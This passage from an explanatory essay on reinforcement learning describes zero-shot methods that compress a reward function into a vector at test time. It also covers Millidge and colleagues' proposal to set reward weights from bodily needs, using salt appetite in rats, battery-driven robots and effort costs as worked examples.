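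A robot can be in far too many states for such a table. The method therefore trains two networks, F and B, whose outputs multiply together to approximate it. Training needs no rewards. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes the training as making the predictions at one step agree with those at the next, as in ordinary value learning. A reward function r enters only at the end, through two formulas that *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out:

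z = average of r(s) × B(s) over many states s

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z

The first compresses the reward function r into a short list of numbers, z. The second gives the value of each action under that reward, and the policy takes the action with the highest value. In practice, the user supplies r by labelling stored states with rewards, typically no more than 10,000 states according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

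In principle this covers any reward function, including one that makes salt attractive for the first time, but how well it works in practice depends on how much the compression loses. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the method has outperformed successor features across a wider range of settings. *BFM-Zero* (2025) controls a humanoid after practising in a simulator without task rewards and learning from recorded human movements. A user can then have it copy a movement or pursue a reward function without training it further. However, the standard guarantee applies to a single unchanging environment, as the definition in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) states. Grigsby and colleagues found that such agents fail when the environment varies.

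These systems are the machine-learning designs closest to the salt experiment. Their knowledge of the world stays in the trained networks, and the input changes what each outcome is worth. But a person supplies that input, and the humanoid has no internal state that would change its goals.

### Letting the body set the weights

Millidge and colleagues also take the need weights as given in their simulations, but they suggest a simple rule for setting them: each weight could be proportional to the best level of something in the body minus its present level. Suppose the best level of salt is 10 units and the weight is a quarter of the difference. A rat with 14 units has a weight of −1 and finds salt repellent. At 8 units the weight is 0.5, and at 4 units it is 1.5, as in the lever example. As the rat eats salt, the weight falls to zero and the appetite stops. A rat could use this rule in a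 state it had never experienced, and the hypothalamus, a brain region that monitors the body, could plausibly do the subtraction.

A designer could connect the same rule to a preference-conditioned robot, so that the weight on recharging rose as the battery drained. This would be a small technical step, but the network would respond properly only to the kinds of weights used in its training. Training on random weights between 0 and 1, for example, would not prepare it for a negative weight. Millidge and colleagues make a related objection to treating hunger as just another observation. An ordinary learner would need to experience salt while salt-deprived before it could learn that the combination is good, and the rats had never had that experience.

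Other models do compute their own needs. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent has a simulated body and is rewarded for bringing it closer to its best state. These models explain how being short of one thing can reduce the appeal of another, which simple weighted sums do not. But according to Millidge and colleagues, the agent learns one overall value, so after its needs change, it has to taste the reward again before its behaviour changes. An agent using reward bases can change its behaviour at once, but it plans as though its current needs will last. A full rat whose weight for food is 0 would place no value on storing food, even if it will be hungry by evening.

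Every design that weights rewards has to treat effort separately. Doubling every weight doubles the value of every action, so the best action stays the same. To make a hungry agent work harder, the designer has to subtract effort from the reward and keep the weight on effort fixed while raising the weight on food. If a lever delivers 1 unit of food for 0.8 units of effort, an agent with a food weight of 0.5 gets 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 from pressing it and should rest. At a food weight of 1, it gets 0.2 and should press. Millidge and colleagues list the energy used by actions among the quantities the brain might track, but they did not simulate it.
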